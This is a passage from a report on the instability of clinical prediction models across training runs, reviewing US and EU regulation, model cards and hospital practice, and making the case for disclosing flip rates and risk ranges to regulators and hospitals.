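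If the product is an ensemble, the maker should describe that too. A reviewer would then know that the software averages the outputs of, say, ten networks, but not how much those outputs differ for a given patient.

The draft deals better with a related problem, picking the training run with the best test result. Under the draft, the maker should keep the test data away from the people who develop the model, and the test patients should generally come from different hospitals. The maker should also write the study plan before the test, justify any repeated tests, and report any differences between the version it tested and the version it will sell. A maker who followed these recommendations could not train 20 networks, test them all and submit the best one without disclosing the others. It could still choose among the 20 using its own tuning data, which is legitimate, but the reviewer might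 never learn that there were 20.

The maker should give a confidence interval with every performance figure. For Disease X, the interval for sensitivity runs from 82.9% to 85%. The test included 5,000 patients with the disease, and the luck of which patients were in the test would by itself produce an interval of

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{5000}} \approx \pm 1.0 \text{ percentage point}$$

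The published interval reflects only the sampling of patients, not variation between training runs. The draft's explanation of confidence intervals also mentions only patient sampling.

Under the draft, if clinicians' judgments serve as the correct answers, the maker should report how much clinicians differ from one another, and from themselves on a second reading. A reviewer can therefore learn how often two cardiologists disagree about an ECG, but not how often models from two training runs would disagree about it.

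### A repeatable device can come from an unstable training process

The draft's nearest equivalent to a stability check is the precision study, in which the maker measures the same patient several times. Repeatability is the agreement between measurements with the same operator and device. Reproducibility is the agreement when the operator or the device changes. (Earlier sections used "reproducible" for a training run that a developer can repeat exactly, which is a different matter.)

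These studies use the released model throughout. Three kinds of repetition are easy to mix up:

| What the tester repeats | What can change the result |
|---|---|
| Same ECG file, same model | Almost nothing, apart from tiny rounding differences |
| New ECG of the same patient, same model | Electrode position, the operator, noise in the signal |
| Same ECG file, retrained model | The random seed, and the training patients if the maker resamples them |

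The FDA's precision study corresponds to the middle row. A product can do very well on the first two rows and badly on the third. Suppose the released Disease X model gives one patient risks of 16.8%, 17.0% and 17.2% on three ECGs, and a model from a second training run gives 23.8%, 24.0% and 24.2% on the same three. Both models have an excellent standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, but with a decision threshold of 20%, the patient would get a follow-up heart scan only under the second model.

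To see why the study misses this, write patient $i$'s estimate from training run $r$ on recording $k$ as

$$y_{irk} = \mu_i + t_{ir} + e_{irk}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the patient's average over all possible runs and recordings, $t_{ir}$ is the part due to the training run, and $e_{irk}$ is the part due to the recording. With only one released model, $t_{ir}$ is the same for every recording of a given patient, so it looks like part of the patient's own risk, and the study measures only the spread of $e_{irk}$. If the recordings contribute a standard deviation of 1 point and the training runs contribute 3, the study will report 1, but the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2}$, or about 3.2.

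Extending the study to cover different training runs would need no new statistics. The draft suggests splitting the variance of the model's continuous output, such as a probability, into its sources and reporting a standard deviation for each subject. This is close to the calculation for the grid of bootstrap samples and seeds. The draft also allows for additional factors, depending on the product, and defines reproducibility broadly as agreement under different conditions that the maker has specified in advance. A maker could include the training run among those conditions, though the draft does not suggest this.

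Many makers won't do a precision study. The draft calls for one "when feasible, and appropriate", and acknowledges that repeated measurement can be impossible or can harm patients, for example through extra radiation. Retraining a model involves no radiation, so that reason wouldn't apply to it. The draft mentions precision studies mainly for devices that estimate a defined measurement. For prognostic decision support, the category closest to most of the models in this report, it suggests survival analysis, calibration and discrimination instead.

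The term "stability study" also appears in the draft, for devices that monitor a patient over time and need periodic recalibration. A hospital that finds the phrase in a device's documents shouldn't assume that anyone retrained the model.

The draft also gives an example outline of a model card, a short structured summary of a device. Makers are free to adapt or ignore the outline, which includes an entry for "precision (reproducibility)". The completed card for Disease X doesn't have one, even though taking a second ECG is quick and harmless. Makers who copy the completed card will probably leave it out too.

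Generative models can fail even the test in the first row of the table, as they did when Yeh and colleagues gave language models the same cases three times. The rules for devices that use generative models are at an earlier stage. FDA (2026) asked for comments in an August discussion paper on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards, and Taylor lists draft guidance on generative AI among the agency's priorities for the coming year.

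### Updates under a change control plan

A manufacturer that retrains a cleared device may need the FDA's permission again before selling the new version. It can avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan in its original application, which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

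The FDA finalized its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The guidance applies to all the main routes to the US market. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also covers labeling duties and explains when a change still needs a new application.

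The maker describes the methods in a modification protocol. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) lists the protocol's four elements: data management, re-training practices, performance evaluation and update procedures. The maker should also say whether each update will be automatic or manual, when it will happen and how many of the installed copies will receive it.

The elements that the FDA names do not include repeated training or a count of changed results, though the first would fit under re-training practices and the second under performance evaluation. A maker can therefore write a plan that judges each update by its overall performance, which allows many individual results to change.

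In the draft guidance's Disease X example, the model is used on 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. It would detect 168 of the 200, miss 32, and wrongly flag 136 of the 800 healthy patients, for a total of 168 mistakes. If the maker retrained the network and the new version had exactly the same sensitivity and specificity, it would also make 168 mistakes, but not necessarily on the same patients. As with the two equally accurate runs of the *Trypanosoma cruzi* classifier, the number of changed results depends on how many mistakes the versions share. It could be anything from none to 336, about a third of all results. The true number would probably be well below the maximum, because an ECG that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. Neither version's label would show this number, but the maker could easily find it by running both versions on the same test patients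 and counting the results that differ.

The hospital should at least be able to tell that the model has changed. Most US devices carry a unique device identifier, and according to the draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, a new version needs a new identifier.

### What the public summary leaves out

Hospitals never see the part of the application that contains most of the training details. The public gets a summary, from which the maker may remove trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The draft guidance recommends that the summary include the type of model, the training and test data, the plans for updates and a description of "the statistical confidence level of predictions", where applicable.

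That last item could include what a clinician would want, such as a range for each patient's estimate, but the only measures of uncertainty in the Disease X example are confidence intervals for figures like sensitivity. A hospital that relied on the summary would know how well the model performs on average and by age, race and type of ECG machine, but not whether another training run would have flagged the same people.

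### Model cards inside the record system

Hospitals often get models from the company that supplies their electronic record system, and some of these models never go through FDA review. A different US rule, HTI-1, covers them. It applies to federally certified record systems, which support care at more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

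The rule concerns "predictive decision support interventions", meaning software that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation. A model that ranks patients by risk of hospital admission would qualify. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers don't have to include such software in a certified system, but those who do must give users enough technical information to judge whether it is fair, valid, effective and safe.

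Developers had until the end of 2024 to supply this information, which the rule calls source attributes. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of them, including who developed and funded the model, its output, its intended use, the uses it isn't suitable for, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users must be able to open a plain-language version from the record system, so a doctor could in principle read it alongside a patient's estimate.

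The attributes don't include repeated training, but one of them, the date of the latest revision, helps a little. A care manager whose list looks very different this month could use it to check whether the vendor has just updated the model, but would still not know how many of the changes came from the update.

Even this information may no longer be required. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes a proposed rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revise seven others. ONC, the office that runs the program, writes in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* that one revision would "fully remove" the requirements for source attributes, which it calls model card requirements. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that this change would take effect on the date of the final rule, and the requirements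 remain in force until then.

According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, ONC proposed removing the cards because nobody has demonstrated their clinical utility and because removing them fits the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first concern is serious, since a disclosure that no clinician reads does patients little good. But the proposal came only about a year after the developers' deadline, which left little time to find out whether the cards were useful. In a February letter to the agency about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels.

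Voluntary cards could partly fill the gap. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, publishes a template with sections on intended use, known risks, development data and key metrics. One group of metrics covers safety and reliability, and the developer chooses which metric to report. One developer could choose the flip rate across training runs, but if another chose a different metric, a hospital comparing their products would have no common figure.

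### European duties, postponed to 2028

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must declare the levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

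This probably doesn't cover variation between training runs. "In those respects" refers to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so two versions with the same accuracy would seem to perform consistently even if they disagreed about many patients. The Act doesn't define robustness to include stability across random seeds, and its examples mostly concern faults and disturbances while the system is in use, though one could argue that a model whose answers depend on the seed isn't robust. Technical standards could settle the question by including repeated training among the robustness tests.

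The Act also has a version of the American change control plan. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment don't require a new assessment. Here too, the provider can agree in advance on how much overall performance may change without saying anything about individual patients.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products. Software that is itself a medical device counts as a product here, so the later date applies to most of the models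 in this report.

That date may not be final either. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) explains that AI-enabled devices keep their high-risk status under the amendments, but that the European Commission has separately proposed making the device regulations the primary framework for them. If that proposal passes, the AI Act's consistency duty may matter less to device makers than what the revised device regulations require.

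### Hospitals that buy models and hospitals that build them

Hospitals can test a model on their own patients. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Nong and colleagues analyzed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey on US hospitals' use of predictive models. About 65% of hospitals used such models, and 79% of those had models from their record-system vendor. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. About two in five had not made the local check that would expose a poor AUC, and presumably had not asked the vendor about other training runs either.

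The Disease X card describes how a hospital might introduce a model fairly carefully. The software runs at the new site for a month while the maker collects data on a subset of patients, and the site uses it for everyone only after that. It then recalculates its performance every six months and emails the hospital and the maker if the result is outside the expected range. These checks would catch a model that works badly with local ECG machines or patients, but not one whose positive results depend heavily on the seed, because such a model's performance can be steady.

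A hospital's best opportunity to see how much a model's results vary comes when the vendor updates it. If the vendor lets the hospital run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks, with clinicians seeing only the old one, the hospital can count how many of its own patients would cross the threshold or leave the list. It can't tell how much of the change is improvement and how much is chance, but it can warn its clinicians before patients' results start to change and ask the vendor to explain the change if many patients are affected.

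Hospitals that build their own models have the training records and the code, so they can retrain the models themselves with ten different seeds or on 200 bootstrap samples. This takes little computing for a regression or a small network on tabular data. They also need to do this more, since a single hospital usually has data on fewer patients than a vendor, and Riley and Collins found that individual estimates become much less stable as the sample shrinks. In the American Hospital Association survey, hospitals that had developed their own models were more likely than others to report evaluating models locally.

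Models that hospitals build for themselves get little outside scrutiny. HTI-1 covers what developers supply with certified record systems, so it doesn't require a hospital to write a card for its own model. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centers develop and use, rather than treating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. RAPS reports in *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* that three experts it interviewed supported the plan. For now, the team that builds a hospital's own model largely decides whether to train it a second time before deployment.

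## The argument for required disclosure and the objections to it

No major guideline or regulator explicitly tells the developer of a clinical model to retrain it and report how much patients' estimates change. The argument for requiring this has five premises.

1. Risk estimates affect the care that patients receive.
2. For some patients, the estimate depends partly on chance in training.
3. Aggregate performance figures don't show how large this effect is, or which patients it affects.
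4. The developer can measure it, and the hospital usually can't.
5. A developer who can find out, at a reasonable cost, about a weakness that users can't detect should tell them about it.

The first four premises are empirical and the fifth is moral. Someone could accept all five and still prefer voluntary disclosure. But a voluntary system penalises developers who publish an unflattering flip rate, because they look worse than rivals who never measured theirs.

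### How well the premises hold

Clinicians don't follow models mechanically. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection, then a result presented as either an AI prediction or an ordinary dipstick test. The physicians changed their minds in response to both, but 41% less for the AI, even though the two were equally accurate. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), clinicians tended to follow a model's survival estimates even before they learned how it had been trained or tested. Chance in training probably affects care less when a doctor weighs the estimate against other evidence than when a care team works straight down a ranked list.

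The second premise is easy to overstate. In Miller and Blume's simulation, changing the model's random seed seldom changed a decision except near the threshold. For most patients, this result doesn't support their claim that eligibility for treatment can depend as much on the seed as on the patient's clinical data. The argument requires only that some patients be affected, and the evidence for that is good.

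Riley and colleagues give several reasons for the moral premise, although they write mainly about sampling variation. Researchers who run a clinical trial have to report the uncertainty of a treatment's effect, so it would be odd to exempt a model that guides the same treatment. Bodies that endorse models, such as the World Health Organization, could rate a model lower if its estimates are very uncertain. Reporting uncertainty can also show which groups a model works poorly for. In a study they cite of cancer patients starting chemotherapy, predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other ethnic groups.

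### A frozen model treats like patients alike

A released model gives two patients with identical data the same estimate. One could therefore argue that patients' estimates are not left to chance, and that a model is fairer in this respect than doctors, who often disagree with each other.

Some evidence supports the comparison with doctors. In *Development of an artificial intelligence bacteremia prediction model*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2023) asked 20 emergency physicians to judge the risk of bacteria in the blood before and after seeing a model's estimate. Two physicians reviewed each case. Their agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.38 once both had seen the estimate, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

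But consistency doesn't remove the element of chance. Suppose a hospital tosses a coin once to decide whether patients born in odd or even years will get follow-up calls. It then applies that rule consistently, but a patient who misses out can still reasonably ask why. A training run also involves chance, and its result applies to every patient. If many hospitals buy the same product, a patient whom it ranks too low will get the same result at all of them, whereas a second doctor might have disagreed with the first.

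The comparison with a coin toss is unfair in one way, because a coin toss ignores medical need, while a good model's seed mostly changes decisions for patients near the threshold, where treatment and no treatment are about equally good. For those patients the seed works more like a tie-break, which is much easier to defend. This defence is weaker when places are limited, because the patient who just misses out may lose a real benefit. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) also attributes much of the unfairness that researchers observe in classification to variance between models, and argues that common experimental practice has masked the problem.

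The objection refutes the claim that a released model treats identical patients unequally. But the argument for disclosure requires only the premise that users should know how much an estimate depends on something other than the patient.

### Seeds that are equally good on average

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, gives the best evidence that seed sensitivity may be harmless on average. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. To test whether the higher-scoring runs had produced better networks, Jordan split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so their advantage hardly carried over to new images.

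The explanation is that the networks made nearly independent mistakes. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong, and $n$ the number of test images. If a mistake on one image tells us nothing about mistakes on others, the variance of the test error between runs is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

The predicted standard deviation is 0.145 points, and the actual figure was 0.149. Only the excess over the prediction reflects real differences in quality. Jordan estimates the standard deviation of true accuracy at 0.033 points, which is far too small to matter to most users.

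A hospital that received one of these networks instead of another could expect practically the same number of mistakes, but on different cases. Jordan describes one image that 36% of the runs got right, so if two runs were picked at random, exactly one would be right about 46% of the time. This result supports the third premise, that equally accurate models can make different mistakes. But it undercuts a different reason for disclosure, that some hospitals get a worse model through bad luck.

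It is tempting to estimate how often two clinical models would disagree from the same theory. Jordan relies on a property called class-wise calibration: if 30% of runs label certain images as cats, about 30% of those images really are cats. Take a problem with two classes and a group of cases for which a share $q$ of runs choose the first class. The flip rate for such a case is $2q(1-q)$. If a share $q$ of the cases truly belong to the first class, a run's expected error is

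$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

Two runs should therefore disagree on about as many cases as each gets wrong. Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers fit this well, getting about 10% of answers wrong and disagreeing on 10.7%. Miller and Blume's clinical simulation does not. Their larger network was wrong for 26% of patients when trained on 5,000, yet its flip rate across seeds was only 0.07 even near the threshold. This is probably because a patient's outcome is much less predictable than the content of a photograph, so all the runs tend to be wrong about the same patients, those with unlikely outcomes. A developer therefore has to measure disagreement on patients rather than rely on a figure from image research.

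Jordan found two exceptions to the reassuring result about average quality, both relevant to medicine. One is unstable fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a task. Over 1,000 runs of the large language model BERT-Large, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 2.08 points, ten times that of a smaller version. The other is test data that differ from the training data. For 1,000 networks trained on photographs, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Hospitals often use models on patients unlike those in the training data, as in D'Amour and colleagues' example of the unfamiliar retinal camera.

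Later work supports both the finding and the exceptions. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) repeats the analysis with a much faster training method and 10,000 runs. In every setting, the variance in true accuracy was at most one-fifth of the variance in test-set accuracy.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports the opposite for fine-tuned language models, where variance between training runs was roughly twice the usually quoted sampling variance. Independent mistakes can't explain a figure that large, because the sum in Jordan's formula is greatest when every test item is equally likely to go wrong, and it then equals the ordinary sampling variance. The excess must come from runs that differ in quality. For a clinical tool built by fine-tuning a language model, the seed may therefore affect how good the tool is overall, as well as which patients it gets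 wrong.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned one language model on 13 tasks with five seeds each. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.07 points, but pairs of runs gave different answers to 4% of the questions. On a harder task about word meanings, 21% of the answers differed. They emphasise a task with 90.3% accuracy on which two runs were both correct only 52% of the time. That figure is presumably a mistake, because two runs that are each right about 90% of the time must both be right at least 80% of the time. The results on the other tasks still show that runs with similar accuracy can give different answers.

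### Spread around what?

If no patient has one true risk, as Barreñada and colleagues argue, it may be unclear what a spread of estimates tells anyone.

This objection is a good reason not to describe the spread as a margin of error around the patient's real risk. But the spread is still meaningful, because changing the seed doesn't change the model's predictors. Two runs that give a woman 8% and 13% are estimating the same quantity, the frequency of cancer among women with her values on those predictors, so at least one of them is wrong. The objection is stronger when two models use different predictors.

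The flip rate avoids the problem because it is a property of the training procedure, like the failure rate of a machine. A developer can calculate it without knowing any patient's true risk.

Barreñada and colleagues still accept models whose individual estimates are uncertain, and disclosing that uncertainty shouldn't automatically disqualify a model. But they want doctors to consider the uncertainty when discussing treatment, and suggest that a model could start by withholding any estimate with an effective sample size below ten patients.

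### The cost of training again

Miller and Blume list the need for repeated training as a limitation of their measures, and Riley and colleagues warn that bootstrapping can take a lot of computation for deep learning or very large datasets.

The number of runs depends on the question. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) deals with speech recognition models and asks how many runs it takes to tell whether one has a smaller performance gap between groups of speakers than another. If the gap has standard deviation $\sigma$ across seeds, the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ gives

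$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs of each model. For one measure of the gap between ethnic groups, $\sigma$ was 0.278, and detecting a difference of 0.5 would take five runs. For accents, $\sigma$ was 1.219, and it would take 94, which the paper describes as "more than anyone will train". These are rough figures, because the estimates of $\sigma$ come from only six runs.

Estimating an average flip rate takes much less computation. A developer can train the model twice and count the test patients for whom the two versions recommend different actions. If the two versions disagree on 300 of 10,000 patients, the estimated average flip rate is 3%. This takes one extra training run, and many developers will already have done dozens while choosing the settings. Two runs are too few to identify all the unstable patients, though, because a patient with a flip rate of 0.3 would get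 the same recommendation from both versions 70% of the time.

A company that adapts a large pretrained model usually can't repeat the pretraining, but it can repeat its own adaptation and report that it kept the pretrained model fixed. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) cites a team that pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds and released every version, but few organizations could do that with today's largest models. The paper proposes a substitute for repeated runs that takes less computation when measuring differences between groups. Someone would have to test whether a similar method works for individual patients.

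A developer who can't afford a second run can still report, for free, that there was only one. A hospital would then know that the stability of the estimates is unknown. High costs therefore justify requiring less measurement, but not letting developers omit this disclosure.

### Stable but useless

A model that predicts a 7% risk for everyone has a flip rate of zero. If regulators rewarded stability, developers might make their models more like this one by ignoring informative predictors or pulling every estimate towards the average.

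Suppose a patient belongs to a group whose true risk is $p$. With $m(x)$ as the patient's average estimate over all seeds and $\sigma^2(x)$ as the variance, the expected squared error is

$$\mathrm{E}\big[(f_s(x)-p)^2\big] = \big(m(x)-p\big)^2 + \sigma^2(x)$$

If $p$ is 20%, the constant model is wrong by 13 percentage points every time. A network whose estimates average 20% with a standard deviation of 5 points is typically wrong by about 5 points. The unstable network is clearly better, but ranking the models by stability alone would put it last.

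This is a strong objection to a maximum permitted flip rate, but not to disclosure. A buyer who sees the constant model's flip rate next to its AUC of 0.5 won't mistake stability for accuracy. Miller and Blume recommend using stability to choose between models only when they are about equally accurate. They suggest that consistency might matter more in routine screening, and that a flexible model might be preferable despite its instability when the task is to tell difficult cases apart.

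A limit on the width of patients' risk ranges would also fail to account for whether a range crosses the treatment threshold. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* uses the example of statins, which doctors typically consider at a ten-year risk of 10%. A range from 30% to 95% may be acceptable, while the narrower range from 5% to 30% may not, so a rule based on width alone would penalise the wrong model.

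### What clinicians do when they see uncertainty

Regulators and hospital committees can use stability figures without showing them to anyone at the bedside. They can ask for an ensemble, refuse a model that is too unstable near the threshold, or request more data. Whether clinicians should also see a range beside each estimate is a separate question, and the experiments on it have had mixed results.

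*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 30 pharmacists checked whether photographs of pills matched the prescription. Each did 100 checks alone and 100 with AI. Half saw only the AI's advice, while the others also saw a histogram of 50 predictions for the image. The predictions came from one network with parts switched off at random, but a developer could make a similar display from 50 training runs. The table shows how often the pharmacists made the right decision.

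| Situation | No AI | Plain advice | Advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI says reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI says accept | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI says accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI says reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All checks | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The histogram made pharmacists more cautious. They caught more wrong drugs but also rejected more correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower than with plain advice. Lester and colleagues consider this a good trade, since a needless second check does less harm than the wrong medicine.

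The evidence that the histogram protects against dangerous advice is weak. Each pharmacist saw only two wrong drugs that the AI had approved, so 83.3% and 76.7% are 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. The researchers also lowered the AI's accuracy from 98% to 79% to produce enough mistakes. The real system would give correct advice to accept far more often, and the histogram did worse in those cases.

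The emergency physicians in the study by Choi and colleagues saw each risk estimate with a 95% interval. When the interval lay entirely on one side of the 5% threshold, their AUC rose from 0.649 to 0.710. When it crossed the threshold, their AUC rose from 0.567 to 0.593, which could easily be chance. The model was also much less accurate in those cases, with an AUC of 0.616 against 0.794, so the gain could have been smaller even if the physicians didn't ignore the uncertain estimates. No group saw the estimates without intervals, so we can't tell from this study what the intervals added.

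Another option is to hide unreliable estimates. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who diagnosed and treated hospital patients with breathing failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 66% without AI and 56% when they saw inaccurate predictions. When the software hid those predictions and displayed "the model defers to you", accuracy recovered to 64%, but the clinicians missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than they did without AI. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A hospital that hides unstable estimates can't assume that its doctors will decide as they would have without the model.

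Clinicians can also trust a model too much even when they see how uncertain it is. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw an uncertainty score with each blood cell classification and still agreed with 12 of 30 wrong answers. Some of the wrong answers had low uncertainty scores, though, so the experts may have been reading the scores correctly.

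In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 420 US physicians to receive more or less information about a hypothetical decision tool. The extra information didn't change their confidence in their decisions or their view of the tool's effectiveness. This suggests that a longer model card by itself will have little effect on physicians at the bedside. The study is weaker evidence about the effect of a specific warning that one patient's recommendation is unstable.

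A range around each probability would also add to the work of busy clinicians. Doctors in a trial of a model that predicts nausea after surgery found that using probabilities took substantial mental effort, according to *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*. On the other hand, a radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know".

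A planned UCSF trial, *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, should give a more direct answer. It would show about 100 clinicians simulated patients with chest pain or breathlessness, with AI estimates either alone or with a 95% interval. Half of the estimates would be deliberately misleading. The registry listed the trial as not yet recruiting in May 2026. Until such results exist, the evidence more clearly supports giving stability figures to the people who choose and approve models than displaying them for every patient.

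### Telling patients

Riley and colleagues recommend that developers quantify the uncertainty of every model's estimates, but they don't recommend that doctors always tell patients about it.

Patient groups involved in STANDING Together, a project on diversity in health data, said they would generally want to hear the uncertainty in their own prediction, as did a group concerned with Ewing sarcoma, a rare bone cancer. One member recalled a consultant saying that a patient had a 70% chance of survival, and now wondered how reliable that figure was. The member said that an interval might have led to different treatment, and would at least have given the family a chance to weigh the treatment's benefits against its side effects. The member called it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware that predictions are uncertain. These were conversations with a few groups rather than a survey, so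 they can't show what most patients want.

The same member accepted that some people would rather not know, and asked whether the uncertainty matters when only one treatment is available. Riley and colleagues add that even a single risk is hard to explain. A five-year risk of death of 30% means that about 30 of 100 similar patients will die, and nobody knows whether this patient will be one of them. A range around the 30% adds a second uncertainty.

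Disclosure could also make patients anxious. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids urges caution because this kind of uncertainty can be distressing and hard to understand. A review that Riley and colleagues cite found that people's reactions depend on their personality and values, and on how the doctor explains the uncertainty. Disclosure can also reassure patients, since a patient who hears that an estimate is precise may trust it more and worry less. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study of their own in which patients felt more comfortable with an AI tool after reading a slightly more detailed description of it.

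These concerns are reasons to let doctors use judgment about what to tell patients, but not to keep the figures from a regulator or a hospital committee, whose job is to look for weaknesses and who won't be distressed by a wide interval. Doctors' judgment also depends on disclosure by the developer. If a patient asks how sure the doctor is about the 70%, the doctor can decide how much to say only if the developer has measured the uncertainty and passed it on.

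## What a useful stability disclosure would contain

Researchers have already proposed much of what developers should report about stability. Miller and Blume offer a checklist of four questions:

- How widely do a patient's risk estimates spread across retrainings, and does the spread depend on the level of risk?
- How often does a patient's classification flip?
- Are some groups of patients or ranges of risk especially unstable, and do those ranges include a decision threshold?
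- Which modelling choices make the estimates less stable, and would a more stable alternative predict about as well?

Riley and Collins want developers to routinely publish instability plots and the average distance between the original and bootstrap estimates. Riley and colleagues hope that developers will also release the bootstrap models, so that others can calculate a range for a new patient. For an ordinary regression, others could instead use the variance–covariance matrix of the weights, or the original data with the code. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues call on researchers to report stability openly but don't propose a limit, because the acceptable level depends on how a hospital will use the model.

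These proposals supply most of the measures for a good disclosure, but they leave out the number of training runs, how many failed, how the developer chose the released model, and how many recommendations will probably change at the next update. Miller and Blume report the effects of the seed and of the patient sample separately in their experiments, but neither their checklist nor the other proposals include this.

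### What the developer did

A disclosure should start with what changed between training runs and what stayed the same. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* is a good example. The researchers divided the patients once, with seed 42, and trained the segmentation networks with seed 1337. They trained the survival models without a fixed seed, and they state that the variability of these models' results between runs is unknown.

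According to *Application of deep learning in prognostic prediction of non-small cell lung cancer*, a review, most studies in its field report neither whether the developers fixed the random seed nor how performance varied between runs. The review recommends disclosing the seeds and the data split in line with TRIPOD, although the TRIPOD+AI checklist doesn't mention seeds.

A useful disclosure would also give the number of training runs, including those that failed. If Deenadayalan and colleagues had left out the three repeat runs that apparently failed to train, readers would have seen only an accuracy of 95.9%. But a developer would never release a model from a failed run, so including failed runs in the spread of patients' estimates would exaggerate the variation patients could have experienced. Miller and Blume avoid this by comparing only runs whose overall performance is close to the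 best. A developer can do the same and report the number of excluded runs, provided the exclusion rule was set beforehand and uses validation data rather than test data.

A useful disclosure would state, in one sentence, how the developers chose the released model. The test result is a fair one if they chose the run with the lowest validation loss, but readers can expect somewhat worse performance if they chose the run with the highest test AUC, which is how Lee and colleagues picked the run for their detailed results.

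A developer with a single run can still say which results depend on it most. Alshamlan does this for the brain tumour system. The counts of withheld and wrong predictions are exact for the one classifier that exists. But Alshamlan also reports that one way of outlining tumours scored 0.02 higher on the Dice scale than another, and warns that changing the seed could produce a difference that large.

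### What the runs showed

The developer should report the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the AUC and calibration across runs, along with the released model's values. The developer should also report calibration near the decision threshold separately.

A disclosure should report the width of patients' intervals separately for each level of risk. In Miller and Blume's simulation, the two-layer network trained on 500 patients had a seed band of 14 points near the threshold but only 2 points for patients with a true risk above 90%, so a single average would describe neither group. Real patients' true risk is unknown, so a developer would have to group them by the released model's estimate.

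The disclosure should include the flip rate if clinicians will use a threshold, and the overlap of the top-$K$ list if they will work down a ranking. Hospitals may choose different thresholds, so reporting the flip rate at two or three plausible ones would save them from guessing it.

Higher risk estimates usually vary more, at least when most risks are low, so a subgroup of sicker patients will look less stable even if its estimates are as stable as those for other patients at the same risk. Comparing subgroups within the same risk band avoids this. Riley and colleagues expect the least certain estimates for people with rare combinations of characteristics, so a developer should check stability for people with uncommon conditions as well as by sex and ethnicity.

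Sampling variation needs separate figures, and the newest proposal shows how to include it in the performance results. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, split the variance of a performance figure into a part due to the model and a part due to the limited number of test patients:

$$\sigma_T^2 = \sigma_M^2 + \sigma_V^2, \qquad M^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_T^2}$$

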